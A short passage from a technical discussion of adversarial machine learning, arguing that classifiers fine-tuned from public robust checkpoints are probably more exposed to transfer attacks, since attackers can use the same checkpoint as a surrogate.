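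A defender who starts from a public robust checkpoint also gives the attacker a surrogate that is already robust. Wang, Zheng and colleagues advise attackers to look for surrogates that are sensitive to a compact set of pixels, as robust models tend to be. At 4/255, they measured much higher normalised transfer rates between robust image encoders that shared a design than between robust classifiers that did not. A classifier fine-tuned from a public checkpoint shares its design and starting weights with the attacker's copy, so its transfer rate is probably closer to that of the encoders, especially if fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly.
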